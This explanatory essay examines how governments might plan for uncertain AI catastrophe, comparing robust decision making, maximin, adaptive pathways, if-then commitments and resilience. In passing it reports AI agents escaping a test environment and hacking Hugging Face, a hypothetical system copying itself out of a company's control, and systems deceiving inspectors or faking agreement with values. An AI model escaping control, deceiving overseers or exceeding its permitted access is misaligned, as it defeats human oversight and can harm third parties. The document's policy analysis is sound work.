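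Mogensen and Thorstad reply on the planners' behalf that averaging makes sense if one of the estimates is correct and the minister doesn't know which. But the evidence may be too thin to support any exact figure, and the most reasonable opinion may be the whole range. In that case, the share of the range that favours a plan isn't the probability of anything. They aren't sure how many people this will persuade, partly because robust planners themselves often describe the probabilities as "unknown", which suggests that a correct figure exists. The reply also doesn't help planners who count scenarios in the usual way, because exactly one scenario will come true.

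A better defence is that planners need not judge a plan by counting the scenarios in which it succeeds. If a plan is good enough in every scenario, it doesn't matter how anyone weights them. If it fails in some, the planners can report the conditions under which it fails and leave the ministers to judge how likely those are. Lempert and colleagues say that probabilities are more useful late in an analysis, when only a few important uncertainties remain. The ministers would have to consider the odds of a sudden attack from abroad, but not the odds of every combination of thirty assumptions. They still need probabilities whenever no plan is good enough in every scenario, but they have fewer to judge and can see which ones affect the choice.

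### Settling for good enough

Mogensen and Thorstad also ask why a planner who cares about robustness should accept a plan that merely meets a "good enough" threshold. The planner could instead choose the plan that ranks first under the largest number of probability estimates.

The economist Herbert Simon, who introduced satisficing, had in mind people who examine options one at a time and stop at the first acceptable one because searching takes effort. That reason doesn't explain why ministers with all the plans in front of them should settle for less than the best.

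Mogensen and Thorstad find a better reason in voting theory, treating each plausible probability estimate as a voter. Choosing the plan that ranks first under the most estimates is like an election in which each person votes for one candidate, while choosing the plan that is good enough under the most estimates is like approval voting, in which people vote for every candidate they find acceptable.

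Suppose 60 per cent of voters prefer a climate policy that combines taxes and subsidies, and 40 per cent prefer taxes alone. The combination wins. If someone then divides it into two versions, one with a more generous subsidy, and its supporters split evenly, each version gets 30 per cent and the tax wins, although nobody has changed their mind. Under approval voting, most supporters of one version would presumably approve of the other too, so the division would do much less harm. This matters for planning because officials can divide almost any policy into as many versions as they like.

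The argument works only if the threshold stays fixed when the list of options changes. Regret doesn't meet this condition, because adding a better plan raises the regret of all the others. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore prefer an absolute standard, and think this is especially important for catastrophes. If an unstoppable runaway greenhouse effect were about to make the Earth uninhabitable, every action would have zero regret, but the outcome would still be a catastrophe. Lempert and colleagues favour regret partly because decision-makers don't want to look foolish beside the alternatives they rejected. That concern seems much less important when many lives are at stake.

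One problem with a fixed threshold is that if a scenario is so bad that no plan reaches it, a plan that saves a million more people there gets no credit. Planners can reduce this problem by using the threshold to remove unacceptable plans and then comparing the rest in other ways, including by how bad their failures are. They can also reject any plan that another plan beats in every scenario. Mogensen and Thorstad accept that approval voting might not be the best voting method, and some of its rivals don't use a threshold. Their argument gives planners a reason to prefer "good enough" to "best most often", but it doesn't show that they should prefer it to every other rule.

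### No agreed model of AI

To use Robust Decision Making fully, AI planners would need a model that calculates a plan's result under a given set of assumptions, and they have no agreed model of this kind. In the carbon tax study, Robalino and Lempert could require their model to reproduce fifty years of economic growth and changes in energy use. Even so, mid-century emissions differed by up to a factor of ten among the scenarios that passed this test. A model of AI catastrophe could not be tested this way because there is no comparable history.

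This weakens the method because the evidence is supposed to limit which scenarios count. Lempert and colleagues warn that a set containing every imaginable future would support no useful argument about policy. For almost any AI plan, a modeller could write equations in which the plan prevents a catastrophe and others in which it causes one. For example, inspectors might catch a dangerous system early, or the system might deceive them, leading them to reassure the public that it is safe.

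Planners don't need everyone to agree on one model. They could run each plan through several rival models to see whether it does badly in all of them. But varying the structure of a model is harder to automate than varying its inputs. All the modellers might also overlook the same danger, and a computer wouldn't find it even by searching millions of combinations of their assumptions.

Max Reddel has proposed in a series of essays that researchers bring this kind of modelling to AI governance. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) also recommends Robust Decision Making, but for a different purpose. The paper is a conceptual proposal and includes no modelling. It argues that AI companies' safety policies concentrate on preventing disasters and say too little about how companies, governments and infrastructure operators would act together if prevention failed.

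Mengesha gives the example of an AI system that copies itself out of a company's control but fails to make itself more capable. The company might expect the government to take charge, while the government waits for the company to explain what happened. Meanwhile, a cloud provider could shut down the wrong machines. Each organisation's plan might be sensible on its own, but the plans could still fail when combined.

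Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry to find such problems in advance. A public authority would keep a library of scenarios chosen by an independent panel. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file what they would do in each scenario, what would prompt them to act and what resources they would commit. The authority would compare the filings and look for gaps and conflicts. It could reward good plans with access to public computing power, or require a bond that an organisation would lose if it failed to act as promised. A basic version would need only some scenarios, willing participants, a reviewing body and regular exercises.

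The registry takes from Robust Decision Making the idea that people can test their plans together without first agreeing on the odds. It replaces the computer model with the organisations' own accounts of what they would do, so planners could start before anyone has built a credible model of AI catastrophe. However, people can work through perhaps a few dozen scenarios, and nobody could use the results to estimate how often a plan succeeds or to run PRIM on its failures. Mengesha warns that organisations could file responses they have neither the ability nor the intention to carry out, and that companies might press the panel to leave out awkward scenarios. Regular exercises would expose some of the empty promises, particularly if the authority did not tell participants in advance which scenario they would face.

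## The case for guarding against the worst outcome

When every plan fails in some scenario, robust planners have to ask the ministers which failures are likeliest. Defenders of precaution have a rule for ministers who can't answer. They should work out the worst thing that could happen under each plan, and choose the plan whose worst outcome is least bad. Decision theorists call this rule maximin because it maximises the minimum:

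Choose the action a with the highest minₛ V(a, s)

V(a, s) is again the value of action a in scenario s, and the formula contains no probabilities. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024) quotes an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner (2006). Under option A, you either receive $100 or are shot. Under option B, you either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. B is the maximin choice, and most people who knew nothing about the odds would choose it too. But A might look better if it led to the shooting only once in ten million times and B almost always led to the slap.

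### When its defenders would use it

The philosopher John Rawls used maximin to argue for his principles of a just society. He thought it was a reasonable rule of thumb in special circumstances, and described three conditions that work best together:

- The person choosing can't assign probabilities to the outcomes, or is extremely unsure of them.
- She cares very little about what she could gain beyond what the cautious choice guarantees.
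- The other choices could lead to outcomes that she can hardly accept.

Gardiner based a version of the precautionary principle on these conditions. He argues that governments should take precautions against the worst outcome when all three hold and the threat is realistic. He thought climate change qualified because the climate is too complex for reliable probabilities, the damage might be catastrophic, and the world economy could manage the cost of stabilising emissions.

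AI seems to meet the first condition. Sunstein asks how likely it is to cause horrific harm within 50 years, offers 10, 20, 40 and 60 per cent as possible answers, and sees no basis for choosing between them. The Axios article *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) also reports that there is no scientific way to determine the odds of AI killing off humanity. Extinction is unacceptable, so the remaining question is how much a government would lose by guarding against it.

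Gardiner's principle supports precautions that require giving up little much more clearly than it supports a long halt to AI development. A rich country could pay for inspectors without giving up much else. A long halt would mean giving up far more, and Sunstein warns that eliminating AI's worst cases would also eliminate extraordinary gains in money, health and safety.

Critics reply that this makes the principle trivial, because a government that can remove a possible catastrophe while giving up almost nothing should obviously do so. Sunstein accepts that few real disputes are this easy. He wants regulators to ask how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and how much they would lose by avoiding it. They can often answer roughly, even without probabilities. Suppose a new technology might bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or cause a net loss of $10 million. Maximin would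 require a ban, but Sunstein might allow the technology because the country could easily bear the loss. This balancing is much harder for AI, where both the possible gains and the possible losses are enormous.

### Does maximin require extreme fear?

Many economists think only an infinitely risk-averse person would follow maximin, because she would give up any gain to avoid the smallest chance of disaster. Sunstein replies that this objection assumes she knows the chance is small, which she doesn't under Knightian uncertainty.

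The economist Milton Friedman, following Savage, denied that this kind of uncertainty exists, because we can treat people as if they assigned a probability to every event. Sunstein points out that an observer could also infer probabilities from how his two Labradors react to cars and strangers, but that wouldn't mean the dogs know the odds. This is a good reply to anyone who treats such numbers as knowledge. But Savage's argument was about making choices consistent, and a minister might still choose better with a consistent guess than with none.

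Sunstein also concedes that pure Knightian uncertainty is rare. Regulators can often say something about the odds, such as that the risk is between 1 and 5 per cent. As with Carlsmith's estimates, a range can settle the choice. When it doesn't, maximin ignores what the regulators know about the odds.

### Ellsberg's urns

*Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) develops a softer rule that uses this partial knowledge. It begins with a thought experiment that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961 to challenge Savage.

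Imagine two urns that each hold 100 balls, all of them red or black. Urn A has 50 of each colour, but you don't know the mix in urn B. You choose an urn and a colour, draw one ball, and win $100 if it matches your colour. People typically don't mind which colour they bet on, but they prefer to draw from urn A.

If you would rather bet on black from urn A than from urn B, you seem to think the chance of drawing black from B is below 50 per cent. If you also prefer to bet on red from A, you seem to think the chance of drawing red from B is below 50 per cent. But the two chances have to add up to 100 per cent, so no single set of probabilities can explain both preferences.

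In Gilboa and Schmeidler's explanation, people have too little information about urn B to settle on one probability, so they consider several and judge each bet by the lowest expected value any of them gives. Suppose, for illustration, that you think urn B holds between 40 and 60 black balls. A bet on black is then worth between $40 and $60 on average, and so is a bet on red. Either bet on urn A is worth exactly $50 on average, so you would prefer it to a bet on urn B, whose lowest expected value is $40.

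The general rule is:

Choose the action a with the highest value of: min over P in C of EV(a, P)

C is the set of probability estimates that the planner takes seriously, and EV(a, P) is the expected value of action a under estimate P. The rule is the ordinary expected-value rule if C contains only one estimate, and maximin if C contains every possible estimate.

Like Savage, Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that anyone who meets certain conditions will choose as if they followed the rule. They kept Savage's requirement that a person can compare any two actions, but weakened the sure-thing principle and added a condition called uncertainty aversion. Under this condition, if you are indifferent between two bets, you should like a mixture of them at least as much as either one. For example, if you toss a coin to decide which colour to bet on from urn B, your chance of winning is 50 per cent no matter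 how many balls are black. Someone with a single probability who was indifferent between the two colours would see no benefit in tossing the coin. Under Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, the coin toss makes urn B as good as urn A. Ministers might split research money between two untested safety methods for a similar reason.

The proof shows that the rule is coherent, but not that a government ought to be averse to uncertainty. Someone who agrees with Savage can say that people who prefer urn A are mistaken. Sunstein also notes that people's intuitions about such bets may tell us little about what rationality requires.

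### Using the rule for AI

The hypothetical inspection programme cost £10 billion and cut the chance of a £10 trillion catastrophe by a tenth. A government following strict maximin would reject it, because the catastrophe could still happen with inspectors in place, and the government would then have lost the £10 billion as well. Under maximin, making the worst outcome less likely counts for nothing, but most safety measures can do no more than that.

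This does count under Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule. Suppose the ministers take seriously every estimate from the sceptics' 0.1 per cent to the concerned group's 25 per cent. The expected loss is highest at 25 per cent, where it is £2.5 trillion without the programme and £2.26 trillion with it. Under the rule, they would therefore fund the inspectors, even though the programme would cost ten times what it saved if the sceptics were right.

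This gives a lot of power to whoever decides which estimates belong in the set. An adviser who persuades the ministers to include 60 per cent has replaced everyone else's estimate with hers for this decision. Planners should record why each extreme estimate is in the set and check whether removing it would change the decision.

The ministers' reasons for being pessimistic also matter. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* separates two reasons to concentrate on the worst case. One is that people lack sharp probabilities, so they decide as if the odds were unfavourable. The other is that they think bad outcomes deserve extra weight, which they might believe even if they knew the odds. Better evidence about AI would weaken only the first reason.

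### Both choices have a worst case

In an earlier essay, *The Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein made what is probably the best-known objection to precaution. There are risks in every choice, so anyone who tries to be cautious about everything will have to reject every option, including doing nothing.

Suppose the ministers are considering a long national halt to AI development. If they allow development to continue, a laboratory might lose control of a system and cause a catastrophe. If they halt it, people might die of diseases that AI could have helped to cure, and a less careful developer abroad might cause the same catastrophe anyway. The worst outcome of the halt is the catastrophe plus the deaths from disease, so under maximin the ministers should let development continue. Someone who assumed that the halt would also stop foreign developers could use the same rule to reach the opposite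 conclusion.

Planners can make some progress by using ranges. Suppose they think the risk of catastrophe is between 2 and 10 per cent if development continues, and between 1 and 12 per cent if their country halts alone (these figures are also invented). If they consider only this risk, Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule favours continuing, because its worst case is 10 per cent rather than 12. If a treaty with rival countries lowered the worst case for halting to 8 per cent, the rule would favour the halt. The ministers therefore face the same question about rivals under precaution as they did under expected value.

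The missing cures are a separate problem because they violate the condition that the planner cares little about the gains. A defender of the halt can answer that it only postpones the cures, while extinction would end medicine. This is a reasonable answer for humanity as a whole if the delay is short, but it doesn't help patients who die in the meantime.

Precaution can also use up the budget. Sunstein imagines a society that faces 10, 20 or even 1,000 potentially catastrophic hazards with unknown odds, and as many that would be very bad but not catastrophic, some with a 90 per cent chance of happening. Under maximin, the society would address the possible catastrophes first. After paying to remove even one, it might have no money left for the disasters it can confidently expect. In the abstract of *Maximin* (2020), he called the rule "a terrible idea" for regulation in general, although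 he thought it attractive under some conditions.

His later article suggests a compromise based on experiments about fairness. When people choose how to distribute goods, most want to raise average welfare as long as nobody falls below a decent minimum. Planners could treat catastrophes similarly by first requiring protection against the worst losses and then pursuing the benefits of AI. They would still have to decide how much protection is enough, since no precaution can rule out those losses.

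### Who decides what is realistic

Gardiner answers the charge of paralysis by arguing that only credible threats count. Without this limit, anyone could block a precaution by imagining a catastrophe it might cause.

But calling a threat credible is already a rough judgement about probability. That judgement is much easier to make than a precise estimate, because planners can agree that a risk is too high to dismiss without agreeing whether it is 1 or 20 per cent. For AI, though, experts disagree even about whether the risk is too high to dismiss. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance that AI will cause human extinction within three decades at 10 to 20 per cent. In 2025 the news site The Conversation asked five experts *Does AI pose an existential risk?*, and three said no. A government that asked a panel to decide whether the threat is credible could largely determine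 the answer by choosing the panel's members.

Planners could instead examine whether a catastrophe is physically possible and what it would take. In a 2025 essay in Scientific American, a RAND researcher described his team's study of whether AI could wipe out humanity through nuclear weapons, pathogens or climate change. They asked only whether an AI system could succeed, leaving aside whether it would try. They concluded that causing extinction would be very hard but couldn't rule it out, and they didn't think nuclear weapons would be enough. This approach gives planners something specific to check, such as whether anyone could make the necessary pathogen, but it doesn't tell them how hard a catastrophe must be to cause before they can ignore it.

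Carpenter and colleagues would keep their scenario writers and underwriters independent, so that the people who invent a catastrophe don't also judge how credible it is. They model this on an American terrorism insurance programme that sends insurers detailed fictional attacks and asks what they would lose. In one, a car bomb scatters radioactive caesium at a named street corner in Atlanta, and the programme tells insurers the size of the explosion and the wind direction. Separating these roles is sensible, partly because a vague story can seem plausible until someone has to fill in the steps. But the underwriters would supply the probabilities that maximin's defenders said nobody could justify.

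### When "possible" starts to mean "probable"

Even a realistic catastrophe may be unlikely, and people can easily forget this once they start planning for it. In *AI could possibly end humanity* (Broad and Metz, 2026), the risk scholar James Hammitt says that people tolerate familiar risks and fear new ones. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni says that dangerous AI is "very far away", and that he would worry far more about a virus escaping from a laboratory than an AI system escaping from one.

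Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) illustrates the precautionary case with a passenger who hears from Boeing's head of safety, just before her flight, that the company's next aircraft have a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Almost nobody would accept that risk. The comparison is persuasive, but it depends on the one-in-ten figure, and the passenger can usually refuse to fly without giving up much.

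Precautionary writers can answer that they never claimed the worst outcome was probable. The political theorist Jon Elster, whom Sunstein quotes, says that people facing real uncertainty can rationally act as though the worst possible outcome were certain, provided their options have equally good best outcomes. A planner can do this without believing that the worst will happen, just as Gardiner's chooser can take the slap without expecting that option A would get her shot.

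This answers the charge of faulty reasoning, but Etzioni also made a point about priorities. If the ministers can guard against only one threat, an escaped virus or an escaped AI system, they need some idea of which is more likely. ABC News reports in *What are the top threats posed by AI* that about 700 OpenAI agents escaped a test environment in 2026 and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. This helps a little, because it makes the early steps of a loss-of-control scenario harder to dismiss as fantasy. However, the developers had removed safeguards for the test, and the analysts ABC News interviewed still disagreed sharply about the likelihood of a catastrophe.

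Sunstein concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable when a catastrophe is a genuine possibility, its probability is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent. If governments end up taking too many precautions, he writes, "well, so be it". That is much easier to accept if the unnecessary precautions waste only inspectors' salaries than if they also delay medical treatments by years.

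## The case for acting in steps and revising at set signals

Adaptive planners think the ministers can avoid much of that waste by not settling the whole twenty-year programme now. The ministers would start with precautions that are cheap or slow to build, and write down what evidence would make them take the expensive ones. They could then wait to halt AI development until tests revealed a particular danger. This works only if the evidence arrives before the harm and the people who promised to act on it do so.

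### How the Thames plan works

The plan to protect London from the sea is a well-developed example of this method. Walls, embankments and gates protect about 1.42 million people along the Thames Estuary, and the Thames Barrier in the east of the city closes to keep out storm tides. When the Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, published its plan in 2012, it knew that the sea would keep rising but not how fast. According to the agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2016), the plan is based on a rise of 90 centimetres by 2100 but can be adapted to as much as 2.7 metres. If the agency had built for 2.7 metres at once, it might have spent heavily on walls that London never needed.

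The agency planned a sequence of steps instead, which flood planners call an adaptation pathway. Planners start with the defences they already have and work out the conditions in which each will stop working. They list what could strengthen or replace each defence, and choose a measurement that will show how close those conditions are. The table combines the thresholds in Climate London's *An adaptation pathway in action* (2021) with the agency's original and current deadlines. An "extreme tide" here is one with a one-in-1,000 chance of happening in any year.

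| Threshold | What has to be ready by then | Deadline in 2012 plan | Current deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| An extreme tide at Southend, near the sea, would exceed 5.24 m | Walls downstream of the Barrier 0.3 to 0.6 m higher | 2040 | 2040 |
| The Barrier closes 50 times a year on average | Walls upstream 0.5 m higher | 2065 | 2050 |
| An extreme tide at the Barrier would exceed 6.5 m | An improved or new barrier, and downstream walls another 1 to 1.5 m higher | 2070 | 2070 |
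| Closures reach 50 a year again | Upstream walls another 0.5 m higher | 2100 | 2090 |

The second threshold is based on the number of closures because engineers need time between closures to maintain the gates. Higher walls upstream let the agency leave the Barrier open for more tides.

Builders have to finish each step before the water reaches the threshold, so the trigger for starting work has to come earlier:

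Trigger level = threshold − (rate of rise × time needed to act)

For example, if the water is rising by 8 millimetres a year and a new barrier takes 30 years to plan and build, work has to start by the time the water is 24 centimetres below the threshold. If the rise speeds up to 12 millimetres a year, work has to start by 36 centimetres below it (these figures are invented).

The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* lists seven options for the Barrier, including upgrading it, storing flood water on marshes and building a new barrier further downstream. The agency will choose by 2040 so that the work is complete by 2070. Until it chooses, it needs to secure land for all the options, even though it will build only one. It also has to consider what each option would allow later, because it expects to need a barrier with locks and a second set of gates by 2120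 whichever option it picks.

The Environment Agency checks the indicators for its Thames Estuary 2100 plan every five years and updates the plan every ten. *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* describes the first full update, which brought the first upstream deadline forward by 15 years and the choice of barrier forward by ten. The update also reopened all the options, because two that had been favoured early on no longer had a clear economic advantage. The required heights stayed the same. The agency's rule is to change the dates when projections change, and to consider another pathway if they change a lot.

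Good records make this much easier. The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), a review of ten years of monitoring, used gauge readings from Southend that go back to 1911. They show that the sea rose by an average of 1.4 millimetres a year up to 2018, but 3.6 after 1990.

Even so, one of the plan's main indicators is very noisy. The Barrier closed five times or fewer in most years, but 50 times in the year from mid-2013. If the agency had treated that year as the trigger, it would have started raising walls decades early. It uses an average instead, and by 2021 it had found no statistically significant increase in closures. Brand and Haigh describe a tool that projects the number of closures by simulating tides, storms and forecasting errors, and the agency used the results to adjust its deadlines.

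The plan is good evidence that an institution can revise a century-long programme without starting again. It is weaker evidence that the method will protect London, because the agency hasn't yet had to choose or build the most expensive part.

### What waiting is worth

Adaptive planners wait because they expect to learn something. Imagine that a company could deploy a new AI system now. Society gains 10 if the system is safe and loses 100 if it isn't, and there is a 5 per cent chance that it isn't (all invented). The company could also wait, at a cost of 1. The expected values are:

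- Deploy now: 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5
- Wait, learn the truth, and deploy only if the system is safe: 0.95 × 10 − 1 = 8.5
- Wait, learn nothing, and deploy anyway: 4.5 − 1 = 3.5

Waiting is worthwhile here if it has more than a 20 per cent chance of revealing the truth, so anyone who proposes a delay should be able to say what researchers will learn during it.

The value of waiting also depends on whether the company can undo a mistake. If it could withdraw an unsafe system quickly and lose only 5 instead of 100, deploying now would be worth 9.25, more than waiting.

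Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply this reasoning to a whole economy. In their model, every industry uses an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, and an industry that has adopted it may be unable to switch back. An industry should adopt it when:

extra output today > μ × λ × η × L

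Here, μ is the probability that a disaster will happen at some point, λ is the rate at which it would arrive if it is coming, and η is the chance that the industry couldn't switch back. L is the lasting loss to an industry that is stuck with the technology.

As time passes without a disaster, μ falls. Suppose μ starts at 10 per cent and a disaster, if one is coming, would take ten years to arrive on average (these figures are also invented). After ten years without a disaster, μ is about 4 per cent. If the average wait were a hundred years, μ would fall only to about 9 per cent over the same ten years, and society would have learned very little.

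In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the best policy is to adopt a new technology first in the industries where a disaster would do the least damage, then in others as confidence in its safety grows. Under this policy, adoption usually begins slowly and speeds up once people are fairly sure that no disaster is coming. Companies adopt too quickly if other people bear some of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing adoption at different rates in different industries or, if that isn't feasible, banning the technology in the most dangerous ones until the risk has fallen.

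Their most surprising result is that society should often adopt a technology more slowly when it improves faster. They assume that a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, so faster progress raises the possible losses too. A short delay also matters less when most of the gains lie far in the future.

Planners who use the model still have to estimate probabilities, because they need a starting value for μ. The model also subtracts damage from output one for one, which Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge may not be right for an existential risk. The case for starting with less dangerous uses seems more reliable than any particular timetable.

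### Lessons that come only from use

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about the danger equally quickly however many industries use the technology. They argue that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. But some problems probably appear only with widespread use, such as a slow decline in students' ability to write, or failures caused by thousands of companies relying on the same model. A government that held back adoption until it learned about these problems could wait for decades without learning anything about them.

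A small trial might solve this problem. In the example above, suppose the company deploys the system to a tenth of its users, which still delays the full release, for a loss of 1, but reveals whether the system is safe. If an unsafe system would do a tenth of the damage, the trial is worth 0.95 × 10 − 1 − 0.05 × 10 = 8, nearly as much as waiting and learning this without any deployment. But if an unsafe system could copy itself and do the full damage from a single computer, the trial is worth only 3.5. Trials are therefore a good way to learn about harms that grow with the number of users, but not about harms that one copy could cause.

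*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) includes both kinds of learning in one model. In each period, a company decides how far to scale up a technology, and it can't reverse earlier increases. The company may know more than the regulator about the danger, and it cares less about harm to others. The regulator does best by capping how far the company can scale up in each period and raising the cap as evidence of safety comes in.

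The cap gives the best guaranteed result whatever the company privately knows. A company that goes slower than the cap may have seen a warning sign or be waiting to learn more, and the regulator should welcome this. Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that the regulator will still want to enforce the cap later, so the policy doesn't depend on a promise that the regulator might regret.

This is valuable in a plan that will outlast several governments, but the model has one regulator and one company, and no rival country. The regulator must also be able to measure how far the company has scaled up and stop it from going further.

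### If-then commitments

AI companies have adopted a simpler version of triggers. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky 2024) describes commitments in which a developer promises to have certain protections in place if a model has a certain dangerous capability, and to delay deployment or development if they aren't ready. Karnofsky helped develop the idea in 2023. He discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has financial exposure to Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

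His main example is a model that could guide a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. He imagines someone with a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. If the model would give this person a substantial chance of success, perhaps more than 10 per cent, the developer would have to make sure that users couldn't extract the advice and terrorists couldn't steal the model. A developer that couldn't do both shouldn't even store the model.

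Nobody can directly test whether an AI model would help a novice carry out a biological attack, because participants would have to make and release a real weapon. Researchers could ask novices to do similar laboratory work with a harmless microbe, but this is slow and expensive. Most testers instead give the model easier tasks, such as answering questions about biology. A model that does badly probably couldn't replace an expert adviser, but one that does well might still be far from dangerous, so these tests work better as an early warning than as a measure of danger.

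Karnofsky therefore recommends a buffer, with protections starting when tests suggest the capability is near. The Thames formula shows why the size of the buffer matters. In an invented example where a model's score doubles every six months and adequate security takes two years to build, the developer would have to start building it when the score was a sixteenth of the dangerous level.

Like a robust plan, an if-then commitment can win support from people who disagree about the odds. Someone who expects the capability next year will expect strong protections soon, while someone who thinks it will never arrive will expect to pay for little more than the tests. Mengesha and colleagues add that governments need to prepare in a similar way by deciding, well before a threshold is reached, who will act and with what legal authority.

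### What the companies did at their thresholds

In 2024, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company to pause deployment and development whenever necessary to keep its safety promises. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor.

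Karnofsky had suggested in 2024 that early commitments could include an escape clause for when a developer outside the system was close to building a more capable model. He hoped this situation was not imminent. The reported exception is broader, because it would release Anthropic from pausing even if a competitor were slightly behind.

Anthropic's defenders can argue that rivals might carry on regardless, that an honest exception is better than a promise nobody expects the company to keep, and that policies should change as people learn. *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency as AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) recommends releasing early versions of safety practices and improving them through use.

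But the change is very different from the revisions to the Thames plan. The Environment Agency changed its dates because of new evidence about the water but kept the required wall heights, whereas Anthropic changed what it would do when it reached the threshold. A related provision allows Anthropic to use weaker safeguards if another developer passes a threshold without such safeguards, which Mengesha calls a relaxation of commitments. A rule like this could leave every company waiting for the others to stop first.

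OpenAI's threshold led to action. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), the company declared that its GPT-6 Astra model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in its safety framework. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities.

The 2024 version of OpenAI's framework was stricter as written. It allowed further development only if a model scored "high" or below with protections in place, so OpenAI would have had to stop developing a model that remained at "critical". OpenAI has since revised the framework, and because the old rule took protections into account, restricting access didn't necessarily break a promise. But OpenAI set the threshold, announced that the model had crossed it and chose the response. Mengesha and colleagues point out that outsiders can't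 reliably confirm whether a model has crossed a developer's threshold.

The two cases suggest that a trigger works better under competition when the company can respond and still sell most of its product, though two cases can't establish a general rule. A promise to stop altogether is much harder to keep, because the company would lose the most at the moment the promise applied. Karnofsky expected this difficulty and warned that voluntary commitments wouldn't stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities. He thought the system would eventually need regulation and probably international coordination.

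Uncertainty about the threshold makes cooperation harder too. Mengesha cites experiments in which people contribute to a shared fund to prevent a simulated climate catastrophe. When they don't know exactly how much money is needed, contributions collapse, even among people who understand the stakes and want the group to succeed. AI companies are in a similar position if they disagree about which capability is dangerous, and current tests probably couldn't settle the disagreement.

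People can also get used to warning signs that would once have alarmed them. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines the commitments someone might have written in 2020. One of its triggers for a pause is an AI system that appears to deceive people or fake agreement with their values. The post argues that models have now met this trigger and others on its list, or come close, and that companies should pause. An author writing with hindsight can choose triggers that have already been met, so the post doesn't prove that anyone broke a commitment. The example is still a good reason to write triggers down early, before the people who must act on them get used to the danger.

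### When the signal comes too late

London's planners have decades of warning about the rising sea, but an AI developer may get very little warning of a dangerous capability. Mengesha and colleagues note that new capabilities can appear suddenly. Karnofsky says that a model may seem harmless in testing and then show a dangerous ability when someone gives it better instructions, extra training or new tools. If the developer has already published the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, it can't recall every copy. A trigger for that model therefore has to work before publication and allow for improvements that other people will make later.

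Sometimes the test itself causes the harm. OpenAI, for example, learned about the danger from its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The damage was limited in that case, but a system that escaped permanently might leave nobody able to carry out the next step in the plan.

Planners could get more warning by setting their triggers lower, but they would also get more false alarms. If a missed catastrophe does 100 times as much harm as a false alarm (another invented figure), dozens of false alarms would be worth accepting to prevent one catastrophe. But a government would find it hard to operate this way. Mengesha warns that false alarms damage a warning system's credibility and create pressure to relax it, so officials might ignore the thirtieth warning even if it was correct.

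Some harms may never set off a trigger. Karnofsky says that if-then commitments are a poor fit for damage that builds up through many small incidents, such as a gradual loss of trust in what people see and read. People also can't set a trigger for a danger nobody has thought of. He argues that some protections would help anyway, such as keeping a model's weights secure, which is useful against many threats.

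The ministers can still carry out much of their programme in steps. They could hire a few inspectors now, pass the law that would let them shut a data centre, and expand the team if tests show that dangerous capabilities are getting closer. But they may have to start preparing the hospitals and power grids before any signal appears, because the work could take ten years and nobody can promise that much warning.

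## The case for general resilience over plans for particular catastrophes

Hospitals that can keep working when their computers fail would be useful after an AI-assisted attack, a storm, a war or a software fault. Some writers consider this the main reason to fund such hospitals. Even if planners don't know which catastrophe is coming, they can strengthen what people would depend on in most of them.

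The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for general resilience in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to change society about as much as electricity did, but over decades, because organisations are slow to rearrange their work around a new tool. Their advice on catastrophes also rests on the separate argument that nobody can justify assigning a probability to a catastrophe.

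### Why they reject the probabilities

In an earlier essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor consider how a forecaster might convince a sceptic. She could point to similar past events, called a reference class. An insurer does this with the accident records of similar drivers, and its estimate might vary by 20 per cent depending on which records it uses. For extinction caused by AI, people have used animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. None of these helps much with the main questions of whether anyone will build superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it.

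A forecaster with no similar past events to study could use a tested theory. Nobody has recorded an asteroid strike large enough to cause a global catastrophe, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out how much rarer the large ones are. Researchers can use data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would darken the sky and ruin harvests. The risk from AI depends on technical progress and on how people govern AI, and nobody has a comparable theory of either.

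It is hard to tell from a forecaster's record how well she estimates the chances of very rare events. Suppose two forecasters know the true chance of every event, but one of them never gives a figure below 1 per cent, so she exaggerates a one-in-a-million danger ten-thousandfold. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that if the two forecast different events, they would need about a hundred million forecasts each before the better one had a 95 per cent chance of scoring higher under a common scoring rule. This overstates the difficulty, because if both forecasters answered the same questions, about a thousand on which they disagreed would probably be enough. But a thousand questions about very rare events would still take a long time to settle, and skill at answering them might not carry over to AI.

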